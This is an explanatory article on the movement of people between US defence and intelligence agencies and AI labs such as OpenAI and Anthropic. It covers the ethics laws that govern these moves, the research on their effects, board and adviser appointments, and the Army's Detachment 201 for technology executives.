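# Revolving doors between AI labs and the US national-security state

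## The military-industrial complex and the rules on changing sides, before 2024

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies it buys from or regulates. In the United States it has long linked the Pentagon with the makers of aircraft, ships and missiles. Since 2024 it has also linked the national-security state (the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the civilian offices that direct them) with AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models. Former military and intelligence officials have joined AI companies, and technology executives have taken Pentagon jobs or joined an Army Reserve unit named Detachment 201. Critics see a new military-industrial complex, in which suppliers and officials come to share interests. Defenders reply that the government and the labs need each other's knowledge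 and get it by hiring each other's people.

Both arguments are decades older than the labs, and so are most of the laws that govern these moves.

### Eisenhower's warning

President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, gave a televised farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. He said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that manufacturers of other goods had made weapons when needed. Now the country had a permanent arms industry, three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the government spent more on military security each year than the net income of all American corporations. He asked his successors to guard against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of this military-industrial complex (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's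 Farewell Address (1961)*).

Eisenhower warned of a potential danger, a more limited claim than people often suppose. He spoke of the "imperative need" for an arms industry and did not want it dismantled. He accused no company or official of corruption, gave no example of a decision the complex had distorted, and did not mention generals taking jobs with contractors. He also did not mention that his own administration's nuclear weapons policy had nurtured the complex, as the editor's introduction to his *Farewell Address (1961)* on Teaching American History points out.

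A second warning in the speech is more relevant to AI companies. Eisenhower said that research had become costly and central to defence, and that Washington was paying for a growing share of it. He feared that federal money would come to dominate scholars and, conversely, that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". His remedy for the military-industrial complex was an alert and knowledgeable citizenry, a weak safeguard.

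### How a change of job could bend a decision

Political scientists call it regulatory capture when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The term does not quite fit the Pentagon, which is mainly a customer of the arms industry and only secondarily its overseer. A captured customer buys things it does not need, pays too much, or writes requirements that only one bidder can meet.

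The revolving door could produce that result before an official leaves, if a programme manager who hopes for a job with a contractor treats it leniently, or afterwards, if the same person joins the contractor and calls former colleagues who are still willing to talk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists both concerns in *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), but describes them as perceptions that such moves create.

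Cultural capture is a subtler route, which works through shared outlook, status and social ties, without any exchange of favours. People who have worked on both sides, know one another socially and admire the same careers come to see problems the same way. Of these routes, it is the closest to what Eisenhower meant by "unsought" influence. It is also the hardest to legislate against, because an official who honestly believes the contractor is right has broken no rule.

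A competing hypothesis is that the prospect of a private salary makes officials work harder and brings able people into government who would otherwise never have come. A contracting officer who wants a well-paid job in industry can drive a hard bargain to show every company in the market that she is good at her job and worth hiring, whereas going soft on one company would show only that company that she is soft. GAO agrees in part, noting that contractors gain skills that people developed at the Pentagon and that the Pentagon finds it easier to communicate with contractors that employ its former staff.

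### What researchers have measured

Former officials with good connections usually know a lot as well, so it is hard to tell whether employers are paying for access or expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by comparing the revenue of Washington lobbyists who had once worked in a US senator's office before and after that senator left Congress. The senator's departure takes away the value of the connection but doesn't change what the lobbyist knows about policy and procedure. Revenue fell by 24% immediately, and the loss lasted.

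*The Power of K Street*, an earlier version of the work by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, also covered the staff of representatives. The typical loss in that version was $177,000 a year and lasted at least three years. Former aides to senators lost more than former aides to representatives, and in both chambers the loss grew with the politician's seniority. Revenue dropped sharply when the politician left office, which is evidence against the explanation that weaker staffers cluster around politicians already in decline and were losing revenue anyway.

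So clients do pay for access. The study doesn't show whether they get anything for it, because it estimates how much revenue the connection brings in and does not trace any vote or contract back to it. Three-quarters of the revenue also remained after the senator left, which may reflect the lobbyists' expertise or their other contacts in Congress. An older survey by Salisbury and colleagues (1989) supports the benign reading. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite it as evidence that lobbyists rate knowledge of policy and process above personal contacts, though lobbyists have an interest in saying so. Neither the study nor the survey can test the idea that ambitious officials work harder, because both look at people who have already left.

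GAO found that 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials who left the Defense Department between 2014 and 2019 worked for 14 large contractors in 2019, as employees, independent contractors or board members. Senior officials were generals, admirals and their civilian counterparts, while acquisition officials were the mid-ranking people who run programmes and sign contracts. To identify them, GAO matched the records of everyone who left the department in that period, about 1.5 million people, with tax data and the contractors' personnel records.

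That figure is 1.7% of the 100,660 such officials who left in those six years. Among the other 1.4 million leavers, the share was 2.5%. The officials had the most influence to sell, but they were, if anything, less likely to work for one of these companies than other leavers, such as sergeants and clerks. However, GAO counted only people whom the 14 firms paid directly, so it missed any general who joined a consultancy, an investment fund or a small start-up. The percentages also count everyone equally, though one general may matter more than a hundred captains. GAO did not examine whether any hire had affected a contract.

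An earlier GAO review, from 2008, came closer to addressing that question. It estimated that at least 422 former officials at 52 contractors could have been working on contracts under the responsibility of their old agency, office or command, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. GAO had not designed the review to find violations, and the companies offered justifications for the cases in its sample. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, was bothered by the record-keeping, because GAO had identified 2,435 former officials at these companies and the companies could name only 1,263.

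### What the law forbids

The main federal rules on moving between government and industry are in two sections of the criminal code, title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 208 applies to people in office, and section 207 to people who have left. In 2017, Congress added a third rule for senior defence officials.

Section 208 bars executive-branch officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that affects their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or any company with which the official is negotiating about a job count as the official's own. An official with a conflict can sell the shares that create it, obtain a waiver, or stand aside from the decision (recusal). The section also covers part-time advisers, who can get waivers somewhat more easily.

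The section has three gaps. It applies only once job talks begin, so a colonel who merely hopes that a company will call next year has no legal conflict. It covers only a "particular matter", such as a contract, a licence or a rule for one industry, so an official who holds technology shares may still help decide broad policy, including whether the armed forces should rely more on commercial software. And someone who joins the government from a company and has sold all their shares in it no longer has a financial interest there. A separate ethics regulation covers that last case, normally by requiring a year's recusal from matters in which the former employer is a party, unless the agency gives permission.

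Once an official leaves government, Section 207 restricts representation, which means contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence it. Former officials are barred for life from doing this on a specific contract or case in which they took a personal and substantial part, and for two years on matters that were merely under their responsibility in their final year. Generals, admirals and senior civilians also face a cooling-off period, during which they may not contact their old department for a client or employer on any official business, whether or not they worked on it. This lasts one year, or two for cabinet secretaries and a few others at the very top. The law treats parts of the Pentagon as separate agencies for this purpose, so a retired Army general can often contact the Navy immediately.

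All of these restrictions cover communications and appearances, so behind-the-scenes advice is generally lawful. A retired general may plan a sales campaign, write the pitch and coach the colleague who delivers it, provided the general does not attend the meeting.

Senator John McCain wanted to close that gap. Section 1045 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2018, the yearly law that sets defence policy, took effect on 12 December 2017. It bars former three- and four-star officers and civilians of equal grade from "lobbying activities with respect to the Department of Defense" for two years after they leave, and one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents for one year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Is the Revolving Door Sticking?* (2018). The ban covers the whole department and contacts with certain other executive-branch officials about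 defence matters.

The ban covers both direct contacts and work behind the scenes because it uses the word "activities", which Congress borrowed from the Lobbying Disclosure Act (Inside Political Law, 2018). Work behind the scenes includes preparation, planning and research, but only if it supports a lobbying contact that somebody is going to make, as the law firm Wiley noted in *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities*.

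Suppose a three-star general retires and joins an AI company. For two years she may not call a Pentagon official to promote its products, or draft a briefing for a colleague to use in promoting them. She may take the job, sit on the board, explain to engineers how a headquarters makes decisions, and advise on which markets to enter, as long as none of this is preparation for approaching the Pentagon.

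The law almost never forbids officials from taking a contractor job itself. The main exception dates from 1996. GAO describes it as a one-year ban, in certain circumstances, on accepting pay from particular contractors, and it applies mostly to people who held key roles in large contracts. Many senior and acquisition officials must also ask a Pentagon ethics lawyer for a written opinion before they accept pay from a contractor during their first two years out of government. The lawyer has 30 days to answer, the department must keep the opinion for five years, and the contractor may not knowingly pay any of these officials who lack one. POGO reports that the Pentagon's inspector general has found problems with how the department ran this system.

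Enforcement of section 1045 has been weaker still. Wiley's *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now*, published soon after the section passed, said it was not yet clear whether a violation could cost the new employer its contracts. Contractors bidding for work must attest that their staff comply with several of the older rules, but in 2021 GAO found that the Pentagon had never considered adding section 1045 to the list. The department agreed to look into it and, according to GAO, opened a drafting case that September. AI labs are more like companies that sell mainly commercial products and services than like weapons makers, and in the same review the commercial companies reported fewer internal checks on former officials than the weapons makers did.

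Since then there have been proposals both to tighten and to loosen these rules. In August 2025 Mills, a Florida congressman, proposed lengthening section 207's one-year cooling-off period for senior defence leaders in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen section 1045. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*, the proposal would exempt one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents. Three- and four-star officers would still face a two-year bar, but it would cover only the part of the department where they had served in their last year. The proposal would also end the ban on behind-the-scenes work.

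The department argued that the section hurts recruitment, cuts it off from the knowledge of its former staff, and is hard to enforce where the work is out of sight. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the department also called the section inconsistent with other executive-branch ethics laws and cited an independent report on the harm to recruitment. Congress had required a review of section 1045 and three other ethics provisions, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre, examined inconsistency with other statutes and regulations as one of seven issues in that review. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called the department's rationale a "cop-out" in Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*, because consulting behind the scenes is the usual way around a cooling-off period.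 The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the law to cover strategic consulting and business development as well, which suggests that it does not cover them now.

A similar request failed in 2020. This one had not become law by 18 September 2026. POGO reported that the House had by then passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212, but that the two chambers had not yet agreed on a common text.

### Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, 1993 to 2024

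McCain's rule was aimed at traditional arms makers, but by the time it took effect, the Pentagon was already courting technology companies. Defence money had helped to build Silicon Valley in the 1950s, but the Pentagon and the technology industry drifted apart after the Cold War, as Bernice Yeung recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. In 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, invited about two dozen contractors to dinner and warned them of deep cuts. Mergers followed, and within a couple of decades five large firms dominated the defence industry. Technology companies, meanwhile, found it more profitable to sell to consumers.

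In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford to win back Silicon Valley. He announced a new Pentagon office near Google's headquarters that was to sign contracts in months instead of years. The office relied largely on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most standard purchasing rules. Their use grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 agreements in 2024. Frank Kendall, who was the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Barack Obama and had encouraged the agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are also the perfect way to arrange a sweetheart deal. They matter for the revolving door because they give officials more discretion, which makes knowing those officials more valuable.

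Project Maven was the first big test of the new relationship. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to help analysts pick out buildings, vehicles and people in drone footage using machine learning. Google was one of the contractors, but in 2018 thousands of its employees protested, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The breach turned out to be temporary. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and eventually Anthropic carried on the work, Maven became a permanent military programme, and in 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons.

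Robert Work launched Maven as deputy defence secretary. By the time of the protests he was a principal at WestExec Advisors, a consultancy founded by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, and Antony Blinken, later secretary of state. Work publicly criticised the Google employees and said he was "alarmed" by the company's withdrawal. According to The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon*, WestExec helped technology firms sell to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the police, and kept its client list confidential. Flournoy described its staff as people who had recently left government, mostly deputies, "who have current knowledge, expertise, contacts, networks". WestExec was therefore offering both expertise and contacts, the two possible sources of lobbyists' revenue. It had also started out as a partner of Jigsaw, Google's in-house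 think tank, though Flournoy said Google itself was not a client "yet".

None of this shows that WestExec broke a rule or won anyone a contract. Section 207 lets a consultant advise freely as long as someone else contacts the government. When the client list is confidential, outsiders cannot check whether Work, for example, had a stake in the argument he was making about Google. He may simply have believed in the programme he had started.

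Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, advised the government on military AI while investing in AI start-ups through his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, an overlap that critics objected to. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and through it helped to draft the department's AI ethics principles in 2019. The same year he recommended wider use of "other transaction" agreements, which he had already praised before a House committee in 2018. He went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where he pressed for more defence spending and faster adoption of military AI. His defenders point out that he knew more about the subject than almost anyone else the government could have asked. But following his advice would also tend to raise the value of companies like those he invested in. Section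 208 is poorly suited to such a case because advice about the general direction of defence spending is usually too broad to count as a particular matter.

The anthropologist Roberto González argued in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, that the military-industrial complex was expanding from the Washington Beltway to Silicon Valley. He cited an estimate that military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, between 2018 and 2022, and thought the true figure was much higher because so many contracts are classified. He also described a "new revolving door". Retiring officials who would once have joined a weapons maker now had better-paid options, and at least fifty of them were working in venture capital or private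 equity, where they could use their contacts to help the firms in their funds' portfolios. He expected this to speed up government funding for young defence companies.

González's fifty, like GAO's 1,718, is a count of people, and the faster spending was a forecast. Spending has hardly shifted away from the old military-industrial complex. The five big arms makers still receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract spending. In 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added up the awards to nine prominent AI firms and found that they totaled $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. González had better evidence about where officials were going, although those he counted had joined investment funds rather than the companies that build AI models.

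## Security officials join the AI labs, from 2024

From 2024 former security officials began to join the AI labs themselves, after OpenAI changed its rules on military work.

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned all military uses of its models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company then removed its prohibitions on weapons development and on working with the military. OpenAI described a smaller change, telling the newspaper that month that customers still could not use its tools to harm people, develop weapons or spy on communications, but that some national security uses "align with our mission". On that account, OpenAI would now accept military customers but still prohibit particular uses. This gave it a reason to employ people who know how the Pentagon buys software.

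### A former NSA director on OpenAI's board

On 13 June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star Army general, to its board. He had run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, and Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks. He had left the NSA only that February, as Roytburg noted in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision* (2024).

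Nakasone also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had formed two weeks earlier to make recommendations on safety and security across the company's projects. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) said when it announced the committee that it would also consult former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

When OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment, it said it had to protect its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The company also wanted his advice on using AI to detect attacks on institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks.

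Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He wrote that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, but did not name it. He presumably meant surveillance, since an intelligence agency might want to read the private matters people type into ChatGPT. He offered no evidence that OpenAI planned to share anything. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* and praised his knowledge of cybersecurity, election security and China.

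Labs have a good reason to recruit security officials for their expertise. Foreign intelligence services have strong motives to steal a leading lab's weights, and few people outside government have defended networks against them. But OpenAI could have had that expertise without giving away a board seat, since Joyce was already advising it on security. A director has much wider powers than an adviser. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the directors of its nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoint the board of the for-profit company and can replace its members at any time.

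Nakasone was still on OpenAI's board and its safety committee in August 2026, when Inside Philanthropy profiled the company's directors. By then the committee could require OpenAI to fix a model before release or delay the release.

The law let him take the seat and help secure OpenAI's systems immediately. But the NSA and Cyber Command are both part of the Defense Department, so a two-year ban on lobbying activities prevented him from selling to the department until about February 2026. In June 2025 The Washington Times called him a facilitator of collaboration between spies and AI makers, without giving an example. The ban was still in force then, so arranging a sales meeting at the Pentagon would have breached it.

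### Policy, sales and security jobs

Nakasone and Joyce came to help OpenAI protect itself. Many of the other recruits deal with the government as a customer or regulator.

Katrina Mulligan joined OpenAI in 2024 after working for the Army, the Justice Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and President Obama's National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy. By June 2025 she was OpenAI's head of federal partnerships and told a Washington conference that she had four projects under way, involving the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the industrial base. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, adds that she had held a senior post in the Pentagon's office for special operations.

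Joel Meyer has a similar job at Anthropic, where he heads work with federal civilian agencies. He came from the Department of Homeland Security. He set up the department's first AI task force, according to *Joel Meyer*, a profile by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre whose advisory board he sits on.

Jobs that involve selling to the government raise the oldest worry about the revolving door, that former officials will get favours from their old colleagues. Federal law also restricts these jobs the most, because it limits former officials' contact with the government, and selling requires that contact.

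Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and on the National Security Council, works on national security policy at OpenAI. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported that Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security policy at the council under President Joe Biden. People with this background know which arguments persuade an administration and who has to approve a decision. The lifetime and two-year bars seldom affect policy work because it is rarely about one contract or case. Cultural capture is most plausible in this kind of work.

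Security jobs raise the opposite fear. Snowden was concerned that the intelligence agencies would gain influence over OpenAI, and through it over its users, not that OpenAI would gain influence over the agencies. Lobbying rules do not address this concern.

In practice the jobs overlap. Mulligan, who works on partnerships, also told the conference that developing AI safely and responsibly requires working with the government, which is both a policy argument and a sales pitch. The think tank that hosted her was the Special Competitive Studies Project. One of its expert advisers, Mike Kuiken, joined an Anthropic advisory council that August. These ties are consistent with cultural capture, but also with a small field whose members attend the same conferences.

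### Anthropic's advisers and its trustee

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025, with 11 members from both parties. Roy Blunt and Jon Tester were former senators, and Tester had chaired the subcommittee that writes the defence budget. Patrick Shanahan had been acting defence secretary, David Cohen deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber the NSA's director of cybersecurity. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby had each run the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and Christopher Fonzone had been the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence. Kuiken and Josh Hodges had advised the leaders of the Senate and the House on national security. The last member, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

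Anthropic (2025) asked the council to find and develop uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, to deepen the company's partnerships with the public sector, and to support industry standards for responsible use. The first two tasks are close to business development.

Anthropic did not say whether it pays the members, whether they own shares in the company, or when they must disclose a conflict of interest or stand aside. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reproduced the company's list of their other posts, some of which could conflict with advising an AI lab. Shanahan ran Spirit AeroSystems, an aircraft-parts maker, and sat on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor. Hodges and Kuiken were serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up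 to advise it on China. Anthropic has Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in the commission's recommendations. Holding both positions may be lawful, but outsiders cannot tell how either man handles the overlap without knowing the terms of the council appointments.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to lock in Anthropic's place in the national-security market. Anthropic had already won a $200 million prototype contract from the Pentagon, alongside Google, OpenAI and xAI, when it formed the council. The council is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's existing business, though it could help with later contracts. Reuters noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a council of this kind.

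The council only advises, so if Anthropic ignored every recommendation, Tester and Shanahan could do little except complain or resign. Fontaine has real power because he also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he had joined earlier in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic and have no financial stake in the company.

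Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and had advised McCain, the senator behind the 2017 lobbying ban, on foreign policy. He had also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said he would help the trust deal with the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk.

His power has limits. In November 2026 he was one of four trustees, and a fifth seat was empty. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

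Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) treated Fontaine's appointment to the trust as a sign that Anthropic and the security establishment were merging. Anthropic says its purpose is to benefit humanity, and the article argued that its choice of trustees shows what it thinks humanity's interests are. This is a charge of cultural capture, which the trustees' lack of a financial stake does not answer, because someone without shares in a company can still bring the Pentagon's outlook to it. But the article's evidence is Fontaine's career and affiliations, and it identifies no decision that he changed. Anthropic also went against the Pentagon's wishes while Fontaine was a trustee. Its executives refused to make its models available for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk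 in March 2026, as Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) recounted.

Two earlier trustees left because of their other roles. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jason Matheny left over a possible conflict of interest, or the appearance of one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left before he took a job at the US government's new AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

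### How many have moved

The best available count comes from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials in the AI industry when first published on 3 August 2026. In an analysis nine days later, the group counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. Its 16 September update put the total at over 100.

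To compile the list, researchers searched for former officials at AI firms, judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly to include labs, chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI. Only about a third of the people on the list had joined OpenAI or Anthropic.

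Many of the recruits had never worked in national security. Meta's nine recruits all came from the State Department or the White House, and one manages its child safety project. OpenAI's 22 include people from the Treasury and Justice departments. But some civilian posts are close to security work. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip factories, and one of them had led its national security division.

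The list covers only one administration, so it cannot show whether the labs hire more officials from Democratic administrations than from Republican ones, or whether such hiring has grown since earlier presidencies. It does not compare the labs with banks, law firms or weapons makers, which also hire former officials. The Revolving Door Project looked for officials who had joined the labs, and nobody knows how many comparable Biden officials went elsewhere, so the list lacks the kind of total GAO had for the Pentagon.

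The timing complicates the argument that labs hire former officials for access. Biden's appointees lost most of their colleagues in government when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. If labs valued them mainly for their connections, as clients partly valued the lobbyists whom Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied, they should have become less attractive to hire. The Revolving Door Project answers that AI companies want friends in the next Democratic administration as a hedge. That is plausible, but the same hires would make sense if the labs wanted people who understand government. The group concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out officials who had planned to stay, but replies that they could have found work outside AI.

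### The moves of 2026

In James Baker's case, expertise looks like the better explanation. He led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, an internal think tank that studies long-term trends in warfare and technology, for ten years, until the Trump administration closed it in March 2025. The Pentagon reopened a smaller version that October. In May 2026 Baker joined Anthropic as strategist-in-residence, to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and the competition with China. He told Defense One that he had joined partly to work on whether present institutions can survive AI "in war and in peace".

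Baker could not have given Anthropic much access to government at that point, because his office had closed and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. He did bring standing among people who work on foreign policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker* lists him as both the think tank's senior fellow for strategic competition and Anthropic's strategist. He can therefore write about rivalry with China as a think tank fellow while working for a company with a stake in the outcome, though the council discloses both roles on the same page.

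OpenAI was also hiring from government, and in November it took on former Army secretary Dan Driscoll as an adviser. Two of its other recruits that year had worked on AI policy. One of them, Dean Ball, had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, from 6 July. The team covers the risks of the most capable models, the effects of AI on jobs, and relations between labs, governments and society.

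Christiano has moved between AI labs and government more than once. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, served on Anthropic's trust, and then evaluated models for the government at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, on which Nakasone also sat. He is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

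Critics of such moves worry partly that officials who draft a plan for an industry, or test its products, will go easy on companies that might later hire them. The conflict-of-interest law does not prevent this before job talks begin. There is no public evidence that Ball or Christiano did this. Ball's plan also covered the whole industry, so any favour to OpenAI in it would have gone to its competitors too. That makes a private bargain less likely, though it would not protect the public if every lab got lenient treatment.

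Model testing also creates a confidentiality problem. A government evaluator may learn how a company's safeguards fail and still have that knowledge after joining a competitor's board. Even if the evaluator promises not to disclose it, the first company can't easily check that the promise is kept.

A law that kept evaluators out of the labs would also have drawbacks. Very few people have tested the most capable models, and a committee that can delay a release needs someone who can tell when it should. Without evaluators, safety committees would have weaker members, and some researchers would refuse government work in the first place. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three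 years. He added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

He also kept his government post, as a senior technical adviser. OpenAI Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which means he will not evaluate OpenAI's competitors for the government either. Evaluating models was a large part of his government work, so the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

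## Technology executives take military and Pentagon posts, from 2025

Christiano holds a government post and a company role at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army set up a unit for technology executives to do the same. Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, makes them part-time officers in the Army Reserve while they keep their civilian jobs. Its number comes from the code a web server returns when it has created something new.

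### How Detachment 201 works

The idea came from Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's first chief talent management officer, who wanted senior technologists to serve without leaving their companies. According to WIRED's *What Big Tech's Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* (2025), he met Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, at a conference in early 2024, and they worked out a plan. The defence secretary's office offered the plan to the armed services, and the Army volunteered to run a pilot, as Defense One (2025) reported.

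The Army did not advertise the first positions. Sankar recruited the other three members himself, and Parmeter defended this as appropriate for a pilot with an unknown outcome. The Army then took open applications. Task & Purpose reported that nearly 150 people had sent in résumés, which the Army's personnel command would screen before a board of officers decided on the applicants.

General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, swore in the first four on 13 June 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named them as Sankar; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. A year later, the U.S. Army (2026) listed Sankar, Bosworth and McGrew in the same posts. It called Weil OpenAI's former chief product officer,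 which could mean that he had left the company or that he had taken another job there.

Three more members joined on 10 June 2026. Dane Knecht is chief technology officer of Cloudflare, which runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Sam Pullara is a managing director and the chief technology officer of Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm. Serkan Piantino co-founded Facebook's AI research group and was later a vice president at Reddit.

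All seven entered by direct commission, which makes civilians officers without the usual years of training and promotion. The Army has long used it for doctors, lawyers and veterinarians, most of whom start as captains or majors. The executives started as lieutenant colonels, a rank that normally takes about 17 years to reach. The law allows direct commissions one rank higher, to colonel, but a colonel would have needed Senate confirmation, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025).

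The 2026 recruits signed eight-year Reserve contracts and owe the Army at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). Members can do some of that work remotely. Military.com put the pay at roughly $10,000 a year, which Sankar promised to give to a charity for soldiers' families. He had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, so any financial conflict comes from his company shares rather than his Army salary.

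The first four were due to get up to two weeks of training, partly online, instead of the six-week course that many directly commissioned officers attend. Army officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether the four would take the fitness test. In 2026 the Army said the new members must pass annual fitness tests and qualify with weapons, but could take the course partly online and partly in person.

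### Did the recusal rule change?

Military.com reported in June 2025 that the four would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department. It found "virtually no systemic oversight" of the potential conflict. A year later an Army spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, said that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. He told DefenseScoop that they must also file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year, and that lawyers review each task (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026).

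These reports can both be true because Howard's rule covers only a member's role as an Army officer. It keeps Sankar out of Army decisions that affect Palantir, but it doesn't stop him from selling Palantir's software to the Army as a company executive when he is out of uniform. That is the more natural reading of what Military.com reported he would continue to do.

The Army seems to have changed its description of its conflict-of-interest rules more than the rules themselves. In June 2025 it already said that the four would come under the same policies as other reservists, some of whom work for defence contractors. In July, Mayes-Osterman (2025) reported in USA TODAY's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield* that the four had been required to declare potential conflicts on forms, and that military lawyers reviewed the forms and could order them to sell investments.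 Sankar told her that he could work only on things where he had no conflict "as determined by lawyers". The Joint Ethics Regulation, which Howard cited in 2026, and section 208, the criminal statute on officials' financial conflicts, are both decades older than the unit. The Army may still have tightened its procedures after the criticism. In 2026 it held back assignments for the three new members until it had reviewed their disclosure forms.

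Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see the members' names and employers, and the unclassified contracts those employers win. As publicly traded companies, Palantir and Meta also publish their top executives' pay and share dealings. But members file a confidential disclosure form, OGE Form 450, whereas generals and senior political appointees file a public one. Pullara's financial interests would be especially hard to trace, since a venture capitalist may have a stake in dozens of start-ups. The Army has not released the lawyers' reviews of members' tasks either, so the public must rely on the Army's assurance that the recusals work.

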